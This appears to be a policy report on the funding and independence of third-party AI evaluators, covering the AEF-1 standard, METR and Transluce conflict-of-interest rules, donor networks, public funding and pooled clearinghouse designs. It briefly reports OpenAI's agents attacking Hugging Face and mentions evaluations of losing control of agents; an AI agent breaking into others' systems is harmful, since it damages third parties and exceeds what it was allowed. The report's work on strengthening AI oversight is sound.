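Acceptance rates suggest that money is short on both sides. The AI Safety Fund accepted 11 of more than 100 proposals, and the Alignment Project accepted 60 of more than 800. The UK's systemic safety programme, the closest of the three to present harms, accepted 20 of more than 300, a slightly lower rate than either. Some of the rejected proposals were surely weak, but the UK programme's reviewers shortlisted 82 proposals.

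It is harder to argue that the best-known labs are underfunded. METR's donors recently committed $71 million, more than ten times the first phase of the systemic safety grants. A small biosecurity group that receives none of that money could still badly need funding.

Catastrophic-risk testing can crowd out other work only if the two compete for the same money or people. They probably do to some extent, since the same engineers could build either kind of test. But Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out joint evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which cover subjects outside the seven in their study. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage of social impact is thin, but it provides no evidence that catastrophic-risk testing is the cause.

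Research on present harms and research on possible catastrophes also overlap. One joint exercise included both Kenya's tasks on fraud and phishing and tests of agents' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so an evaluation of whether agents can break into computers is about a present harm as well as a possible catastrophe.

### Whose priorities these are

Company money doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the same subjects attract people who don't take it. METR, for example, chose to study whether developers could lose control of their agents. Sentinel Bio exists to prevent pandemics. Philanthropists also backed the AI Safety Fund. If the companies withdrew, donors would probably keep paying for tests of biological and cyber risks.

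Government priorities also affect which evaluations get done. Public institutes, not companies, divided up the work in the joint tests, where Kenya had no recorded role in running models. Foundations can support a very different agenda, such as Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study, which had a Hewlett Foundation grant.

The clearest effects of company support are narrow. Credits make the provider's own models cheaper to test, and paid contracts favour tests the client can use. Companies also control information about energy and labour that outsiders need, and the interviews suggest that some withhold it because it could be embarrassing. A foundation could pay a lab to study those subjects, but the lab would still need information from the companies.

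Funds could make it much easier to distinguish their preferences from researchers' by publishing the subject of every proposal they receive, without naming the applicants. The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals in its second round and has published the titles of 11. If 30 of the others were about synthetic media, the fund chose not to support that subject, whereas if only two were, few researchers wanted to study it on the fund's terms.

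## Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators

A lab can decide in advance which offers of money, credits or jobs it will accept from developers and what it will disclose. Since December 2025, labs have also had a shared standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluation lab, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Dave and colleagues list METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and Princeton's HAL team among the other founding members, and note that the European AI Office has endorsed the key provisions. Kalkar and colleagues list staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio among AEF-1's authors. The evaluators who helped write these rules know where the pressure on evaluators comes from, but they also have a reason to avoid any rule that their own labs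 would break.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 covers the conditions of the work as well as money. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator must at least be able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally study the model's internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. By this measure, a lab is less independent if its credits run out halfway through an evaluation.

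*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites AEF-1 as requiring that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under Requirement 2.3, the lab must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Under Section 2.2, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, the company whose system is being tested must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A checklist at the end of the document covers specific ties, such as whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer. METR completed the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report.

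The standard requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer and disqualifies those under a developer's financial control. The two can be hard to tell apart. A startup that gets 60% of its revenue from one developer depends on that developer, which could probably get its way on most things by threatening to leave, even without shares or a board seat.

AEF-1 also assumes that an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed, as Adan and colleagues point out. Better drafting could not remove this limit. AEF-1 can show that a particular evaluation fell short, but it does not help a lab that no developer will give access to.

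### Pay and editorial control

A ban on pay that depends on results is the easiest rule to write. It covers a bonus for a good score and a refund for a bad one. It should also cover payment in the developer's shares, because a damaging report could lower their value.

Labs that share this rule can still disagree about taking money at all. Apollo Research, unlike METR, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve to be paid as they are in established industries. Apart from these fees, Apollo does not accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This distinction makes some sense, because a grant is closer to a favour, while a company that pays the going rate is owed nothing beyond the work.

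Apollo published that rule on 26 November 2025. Fifteen days later, the Frontier Model Forum named Apollo as a recipient of a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic had paid into. Apollo may not have broken its rule, since the money came from a fund and not directly from a company it evaluates. But labs should specify whether their rules on grants cover money that reaches them through an intermediary.

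Evaluators need safeguards beyond a promise of editorial control. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes an assessment service that fixes its clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before anyone looks at a system's output. The applicant can correct facts but cannot control the ratings or conclusions. Fixing the criteria early guards against an evaluator choosing a lenient pass mark after seeing the score, which could happen even if the evaluator had full control of the report and the right to publish it.

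Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies comment on drafts at set points to correct errors or supply missing context. The auditor would document the company's response and, where appropriate, include it in the final record, so that readers could see each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration. This process would be a clear improvement on the one used for the system card summaries that METR drafted and Anthropic edited.

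### Shares, former employers and recusal

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict out of the work it affects. It is more reliable than disclosure, since readers don't have to guess how much a tie mattered, but it can leave a small lab short of staff. Suppose two of a lab's five researchers used to work at Google and still hold shares in it. Recusing them from every evaluation of Gemini removes 40% of the researchers, and they may be the two who know the model best.

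Brundage and colleagues propose that the person leading an audit hold no direct equity in the company and disclose any indirect holding, while others on the team could hold shares if they disclose them. They worry that a complete ban would leave too few qualified auditors, because many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

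Direct equity, meaning shares or options in the company itself, can create a much larger financial stake than an indirect holding, such as an index fund that includes the company. An evaluator with $200,000 in a fund that invests 4% in Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an $8,000 stake in Alphabet, and one report will hardly change the value of that stake. A former employee with $500,000 in options has far more to lose.

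Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before people who have recently left a developer can audit it. If that would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question without leading the audit. A lab could abuse this by appointing a lead auditor who leaves the real work to the subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

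### METR and Transluce compared

METR and Transluce are both nonprofits that helped found the Forum, but their rules differ a good deal. The table compares them, using the summary on METR's website, the terms of METR's recent agreements, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026.

| Subject | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | Refuses it | May accept it, including for evaluations and products |
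| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them from employees of frontier companies | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue each year |
| Paid evaluations | Takes no payment from AI companies | Allowed if both Transluce and the developer disclose the payment; none so far |
| Free credits and tokens | Accepts them for evaluations, research and engineering | May accept them; discloses them in the research that uses them |
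| Editorial control | Varies by agreement | Refuses funding that gives the funder control or rules out areas of research |
| Staff shareholdings | General commitment to reduce conflicts and disclose any that remain | Recuses anyone with a significant financial interest, including through a spouse, partner or dependant |
| Disclosure with results | Conflicts it could not remove | Conflicts, including funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees |
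| Ceiling on income from developers | Zero for cash | No fixed ceiling |

METR's rule on cash is stricter and easier to check. Elizabeth Barnes wrote earlier that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers, but METR has since replaced that ceiling with a ban. Few small labs could copy the ban, because they would need other donors to replace all the money they turned away.

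Transluce's policy is a more useful model for a lab that cannot afford to refuse industry money. It is also unusually specific about which people and organizations it covers. An "AI developer" includes affiliated bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation, and "personnel" includes board members and contractors whom Transluce staff directly supervise.

Transluce's definition of funding is weaker because it covers only monetary donations or revenue, which excludes credits. Read literally, the ban on editorial control does not stop Transluce from accepting credits that come with a right to approve its papers, like the ones Thinking Machines Lab offers, though Transluce would probably refuse such terms. Similarly, if a developer's credits supported one Transluce project but not a later evaluation of that developer, the policy's specific clauses would not require the evaluation to disclose them. Adding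 "or in-kind support" to the definition would close both gaps.

METR has a complete ban on cash, but it doesn't publish yearly figures for its free tokens, so readers can't tell whether one company supplies most of them.

### Limits on income from one company

Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other fields, such as financial auditing, usually treat dependence on one client as a concern once that client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They think a similar limit may suit AI, but doubt that either figure would work because there are so few frontier developers.

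A firm whose only income is equal fees from its clients needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15% of its income, and ten to keep each one to 10%. A lab that tests only frontier models may not find ten developers to work for. It could set a higher limit on each client's share or earn money elsewhere, for example by testing products for hospitals and banks.

The result also depends on what the lab counts as income. Suppose a lab has $4 million a year in cash income, including $300,000 from a developer that also gives it API credits worth $400,000 at list price.

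**Cash only: $300,000 ÷ $4,000,000 = 7.5%**

**Cash and credits: ($300,000 + $400,000) ÷ ($4,000,000 + $400,000) = 15.9%**

The lab is comfortably inside both limits if only cash counts but exceeds both if credits count too, even though its relationship with the developer is the same either way. A developer can also easily get around a cash-only rule by cutting its payments and increasing its credits.

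Counting credits requires valuing them. If they cost the developer 40 cents per dollar of list price, they are worth $160,000 and the lab's dependence is 11.1%. If the lab would have bought only $80,000 worth of tokens with its own money, its dependence is 9.3%. The same gift can therefore put the lab above both limits, between them, or below both. List price is probably the best choice for a rule, because outsiders can check it and the lab cannot lower it by claiming that it didn't need the tokens.

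A nonprofit must also decide whether to calculate a client's share from its fees or its total income. The limits in accounting are shares of fees, but most of this lab's $4 million could be donations. If it earned only $1 million in fees, the developer would account for 30% of them. The share of total income is the better measure of whether the lab would survive losing the client. The share of fees is more useful for judging how much the people who sell and carry out the paid work depend on that client, since their jobs may be at risk even if the lab is not.

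Meeting even a well-designed limit on income from one client doesn't show that a lab is independent of the industry. A lab could earn 14% of its income from each of four developers, staying under a 15% limit, and still get 56% of its income from companies with many of the same interests. Percentage limits also don't account for a lab's reliance on developers for access to unreleased models.

A sensible disclosure would give the developer's share of the lab's funding in cash alone, its share with credits counted at list price, and the total from all developers. It would also list any access that only the developer can provide. A small lab could prepare this in an afternoon if it keeps a record of the credits it uses.

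Brundage and colleagues regard limits and disclosure as safeguards, but think the way auditors are paid needs a more basic change. They recommend urgent research into payment models that don't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit, with progress by the end of 2026. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they would be paid through the models they are asking for.

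### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

AEF-1 came out before the largest developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026, the same day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, many of whom lead or work for evaluation organisations.

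The letter asks for editorial control and a ban on contingent pay. It also asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies and have no "other significant commercial business with them". Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, would have trouble meeting the last condition. A lab that sells only evaluations could meet it, because it restricts only other business.

The letter would let a company redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. Anthropic could probably defend many of its redactions in METR's November assessment as protecting intellectual property, but a research method that is a valuable secret in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. Under the letter's terms, readers would eventually see the evidence and could judge whether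 METR had interpreted it correctly.

According to the letter, evaluators should also be able to speak promptly and directly to a company's board, which would help if managers were slow to pass on a warning. Evaluators should have the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The Forum wants companies to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and wants funding to continue even after an unflattering report. A lab's own policy has no close equivalent to this condition on retaliation. The lab can promise not to soften its findings, but someone else has to commit money in advance to guarantee its income if it keeps that promise.

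All of these conditions concern whether an evaluator can reach and publish an honest conclusion, not whether the company acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's first post on the Forum, in November 2026, criticised its members' ties to the AI industry. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. After reading it, Bak-Coleman argued in a second post on 3 December that the standard has serious loopholes and ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page.

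#### Recent jobs and job offers

The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, recently consulted for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman is right about this wording and right that it is unusual. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

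Section 2.4 more broadly requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This covers a job offer from the company under test, but evaluators have to recognise the conflict without a prompt.

Bak-Coleman's examples suggest that this works only some of the time. One person on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered no to the checklist question, but disclosed the talks itself. For the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, METR credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist, completed under the same standard, did not mention this tie. A question about ties in the past four years and any current job talks would probably have caught both.

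#### Competitors and relatives

Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under test but does not mention its competitors. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, section 2.2 would allow it, but section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. US heart associations have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss the affected recommendations but cannot vote on them.

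The objection about relatives is harder to settle with a rule. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister, and no question on the checklist would reveal the transfer. Transluce's mandatory recusal rule has the same gap, because it covers a spouse, partner or dependant but not a sibling.

Friendships are even harder to write rules for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would generally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosing them doesn't remove them. In a field this small, a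 lab that recused everyone with a friend at a major developer might have nobody left to do the work. It can at least keep close friends and former partners of the people under assessment off the team that assesses them.

#### Future access

Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about bans on contingent pay. Any standard that a lab adopts by itself shares this limitation, because the developer decides whom to invite. Adding a question to the checklist would not help much, since nearly every lab that tests unreleased models would answer yes. The letter's protection against retaliation comes closer to a solution, if developers put it into contracts that guarantee access for a fixed period.

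#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that a lab's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the invented example, the same man invests in the developer and funds the evaluator through his charity. Section 2.4 might cover this as a potential conflict, but only if the evaluator knows about the investment and considers it relevant.

A donor's shares in a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the developer's own payments. If a donor gives a lab $1 million a year and owns $50 million of shares in a developer, a report that reduced the shares' value by 2% would cost the donor as much as a year's donations. The donor may never mention the shares and may want the truth, but the lab has the same reason to be cautious about criticizing the developer as if the developer had paid it directly.

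METR's ban and Transluce's yearly disclosure both focus on employees. Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money, so its figures would omit outside investors and former employees who kept valuable shares. Labs could ask every donor who provides more than a set share of their income, perhaps 5%, to declare any direct stake in a frontier developer. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy, but a lab could accommodate them by publishing only the total share of its income that comes from people with such stakes.

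## Donations, public money and pooled funds

A lab that wants less support from developers can ask donors or governments for money. It could also work for a pooled fund, if someone sets one up to assign evaluators to developers.

### Donors to METR and Epoch

The $71 million METR raised in the six months to August 2026 is in commitments, so some of it may arrive over several years. It is still a very large sum for a nonprofit with 27 technical staff. METR could have used less than 1% of it to pay list price for every token in its OpenAI investigation, though no donation would have obliged OpenAI to give METR the transcripts.

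METR names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. METR does not publish how much each one gave, so readers can't tell whether it could afford to lose its largest donor.

Epoch AI depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI publishes amounts for nearly all its donations of $70,000 or more. Since June 2022, Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with published amounts, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. For comparison, accountants start to worry about a firm's dependence on a client when that client provides 15% of the firm's fees.

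Coefficient Giving doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to want a particular score. But Epoch would probably have to lay off many of its staff if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, which gives Epoch a reason to keep working on subjects the funder cares about.

Coefficient Giving's separate $600,000 for computing, from July 2026, is more flexible than API credits, since Epoch can presumably spend it on any developer's models. It would pay for testing 26 models on MirrorCode at the lower estimate given earlier, $22,600 a model, but only two at the higher estimate of $234,000.

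Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group that expects to be busiest during an AI boom, but it creates a possible conflict of interest because Epoch also publishes benchmark scores. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, and Transluce holds no assets tied directly to the value of AI developers. Epoch could address the concern by publishing its holdings in companies whose models it tests.

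### Gifts from developers' employees

In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave no money.

Anthropic's managers cannot cancel an employee's donation the way they could cancel the company's own, and some employees may donate because they want tougher scrutiny of their own company. But employees of AI companies often hold shares or options, so they can have the same conflict of interest as any other donor with a stake in a developer.

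The number of donors also matters. If a lab with an income of $10 million gets 32% of it from 40 people, each gives $80,000 on average, and the lab can easily survive losing one. If one person gives the whole $3.2 million, that person has as much influence as a major client. Transluce's disclosure would be more useful if it included the number of employee donors and the largest donor's share.

METR would once have accepted gifts on this scale, except from senior decision-makers, because its old ceiling was half its funding. It now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts made through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice. Many wealthy people give this way, and without that phrase an employee could get around the ban by having the charity send the money.

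### One network of investors, charities and evaluators

Bak-Coleman argued in November 2026 that donations do not separate evaluators from the industry. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create and support evaluation labs, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and labs. Many of the charities are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on work related to risks from advanced AI.

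Rajiv Dattani is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, for a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding, and for Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

Some donors to evaluation labs have ties to investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch and METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also given to both labs.

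The claim that charities created the labs is weaker. METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in late 2023. RAND and Princeton, which also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, are much older than effective altruism. Bak-Coleman accepts that the network does not include every member of the Forum, citing the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception.

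Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He then imagines BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably not consider that evaluator independent.

He expects critics to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it. Moving shares to a charity stops the donor from profiting personally, but some of the financial interest remains. If a charity holds $500 million of shares in a developer and they lose a fifth of their value, the charity has $100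 million less to give away, and evaluation labs may receive less as a result.

This network may not make its members lenient. Many of the donors support evaluation because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a lab that wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger instead of hiding it. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026, which is hard to explain if the network exists to protect its investments.

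The network probably has more influence on which risks labs study and which assumptions they leave unquestioned. People who share funders, former employers and offices may also be slow to criticise one another's methods. Money from outside the network would help with both problems, but it would not give an evaluator any power over a developer. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and this would still be true if all METR's donors had no ties to the industry.

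### Government grants and contracts

Governments already pay some of these labs. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. Epoch AI consulted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and studied computer chips for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious British research. Neither lab publishes the amounts. Amounts are easier to find for Britain's systemic safety grants and the Alignment Project, although companies supply part of the Alignment Project's money.

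The European AI Office has contracts with both METR and Epoch, but again the sums are not published. METR advises the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and describes the income as a small part of its total. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU has also appointed 60 independent experts. They can give regulators advice that does not come from developers, but appointing them does not fund a lab's staff or computing.

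NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the federal government invest in people and tools for AI accountability. The government's AI Safety Institute later made an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, to evaluate models. The announcement did not include a price. In June 2025, Meta, which develops AI models itself, bought 49% of Scale. A public body that hires a private evaluator needs the right to end the agreement if the evaluator's ownership changes.

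The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes CAISI's budget as "very limited" and proposes giving some evaluation work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These nonprofit centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so developers could not become their clients.

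The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start, so the running costs would be about $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation. That is far more than the price of the tokens because it includes salaries, secure computers and reports. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a more ambitious plan to expand CAISI, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, plus $67 million to $155 million a year. Congress has not funded either proposal.

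The results of publicly funded tests may not be published. The research centres would test models against classified benchmarks and send classified reports to the government, and the director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, criticises the White House's existing testing framework for keeping its criteria and reasoning secret. Outside researchers could not check whether the government had treated companies fairly or missed a serious fault. It is reasonable to keep the details of a cyberattack secret, but the government could publish the evaluator's name, the model version tested and a general conclusion.

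### How a clearinghouse would work

Under pooled payment, developers would still pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluator. Anthropic has said it would prefer this kind of arrangement to paying Accenture directly. The main American design is in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each evaluation. They argue that Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

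Kalkar and colleagues develop a more detailed version with compulsory fees. They refer to evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Some of them work for Humane Intelligence, a company in this field, so they might benefit from the fund they propose. With their details added, a clearinghouse would work as follows:

1. Developers pay before an evaluation begins. The Federation's plan lets them opt in, while Kalkar and colleagues want a law that compels them. Larger and more complicated jobs would cost more.
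2. A fund administrator holds the money. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern it, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget and the fees.
3. A separate body accredits labs for particular kinds of work. A lab that can assess an AI tutor would not automatically qualify to test for cyberattacks.
4. Accredited labs bid by submitting a plan and a price. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, then compares the cost of the rest. If several labs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
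5. A developer can challenge the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot name a replacement. An arbitrator settles disputes about access, and a panel of other evaluators can review disputed findings.
6. The administrator pays the lab as it completes agreed stages, without needing to see the findings. The lab earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

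Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve money for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The reserve is vital because repeat measurements were also part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

In an invented example, a fund pays for 20 evaluations a year at $1.5 million each, or $30 million. It spends another $6 million on repeats and $4 million on administration, making $40 million in total. Four large developers pay $8 million each, and eight smaller ones pay $1 million each.

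A lab would no longer lose a client by writing a harsh report. But if the scheme were voluntary, a large developer that disliked its report could leave, and the fund would lose a fifth of its income and access to that developer's future models. The other developers would have to pay more or accept fewer evaluations. Compulsory fees would remove this threat, which is a good reason to prefer them once a law can support them.

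#### Models from other industries

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues use this as a warning about letting AI companies choose their evaluators and look at several industries that limit the payer's influence.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | Weakness as a model for AI |
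|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees required by law | A government agency reviews the evidence | It needs a large public agency with its own experts |
| US company audits | Companies pay their auditors, plus a compulsory fee for an oversight board | The board inspects the auditors' work | Companies still choose their auditors |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | It funds research, not urgent checks before a product's release |
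| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about online posts | Meta, through a trust it cannot revoke | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early | The board needs Meta to keep adding money |

Drug approval is the best precedent for compulsory fees, but the board that oversees company audits is a better guide to checking the evaluators. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into the trust that funds its Oversight Board. A similar trust could protect AI evaluators for several years, but they would have reason to worry about the next payment as the money ran down.

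### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for recognising independent evaluators but does not create a pooled fund. The law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary system, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating evaluators as IVOs and to decide how it will suspend those that break the rules. The first designations could come later, because the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires only the application requirements, criteria and procedures by then. Stan, however, describes the date as the deadline for certifying evaluators.

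The law allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The IVO must not rely on that company for its operations or management. Every year, it must report any funding changes that could affect its independence. If it removes sensitive details from the report, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

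These rules would suit Apollo Research, which charges developers a market price. They let a developer choose its evaluator or hire none. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have presumed in some injury lawsuits that developers had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model. That would have given developers a strong reason to get a certificate and to seek the most lenient certifier. Later versions would have created a state commission that could charge evaluators fees. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed.

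A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029. The registry should make it easier to find evaluators and compare their disclosures, but a small lab will still need to find a client.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create much more demand. It would require large developers to have a federally licensed IVO assess them every six months. As with the Illinois audits, much would depend on who picks the evaluator.

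### Objections to pooled payment

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. The hypothetical fund above would spend $40 million a year, a fifth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest alongside Accenture. The fees would burden a startup with one small model more heavily, so Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale. They would also require evaluation only for uses that carry serious risks. Taxpayers could contribute, as they do to research on air pollution, but developers create the risk and can afford to pay for checking it.

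The companies that pay for a pool could also come to influence it. If a committee chooses the evaluators, developers have more reason to care who sits on it. Fixed terms, public rules, recusal and a ban on company votes would help. The AI Safety Fund changed administrators and is now run by an industry body, which shows why the rules should also cover who takes over if the original administrator closes.

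Even with those rules, most people qualified to compare technical bids will have worked for a developer or an evaluation lab, or received money from the same few charities, so the committee could reproduce the network that Bak-Coleman describes. Including experts from fields such as medicine, aviation and computer security would reduce this risk, although they would need time to learn about AI evaluation. Governments can influence a pool too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political changes and government salary limits.

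Slow selection is a more serious practical problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release models about two months apart. If labs had three weeks to bid, the developer had one week to object, and the contract took two more weeks, then six of those eight or nine weeks would pass before testing began. The fund could avoid this delay by assigning a lab to each developer in advance, for perhaps two years. The lab could then start work as soon as a new model was ready, and would already know the developer's systems. But the lab might also become too friendly with the developer's staff, so the fund should rotate the labs and have others repeat some of their tests.

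Accreditation could shut out small labs. If the paperwork and security checks cost $100,000 a year, that is 5% of a $2 million budget but only 0.1% of a $100 million one. Kalkar and colleagues would match the requirements to a lab's size, so that a small lab might need written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations but not a compliance department. Labs could also bid together, with one responsible for the whole job, and new labs could apply for grants to develop their methods.

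Paying in stages could also exclude small labs, because they would have to cover their own costs until each payment arrived, as they do with the UK government's Alignment Project grants. Since developers would pay the fund in advance, the fund could give the lab some of the money at the start.

A pool would also need legal power to obtain information, because a developer that cannot choose its evaluator can still withhold evidence from it. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require access and to let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding. A developer could then no longer pass by withholding evidence.
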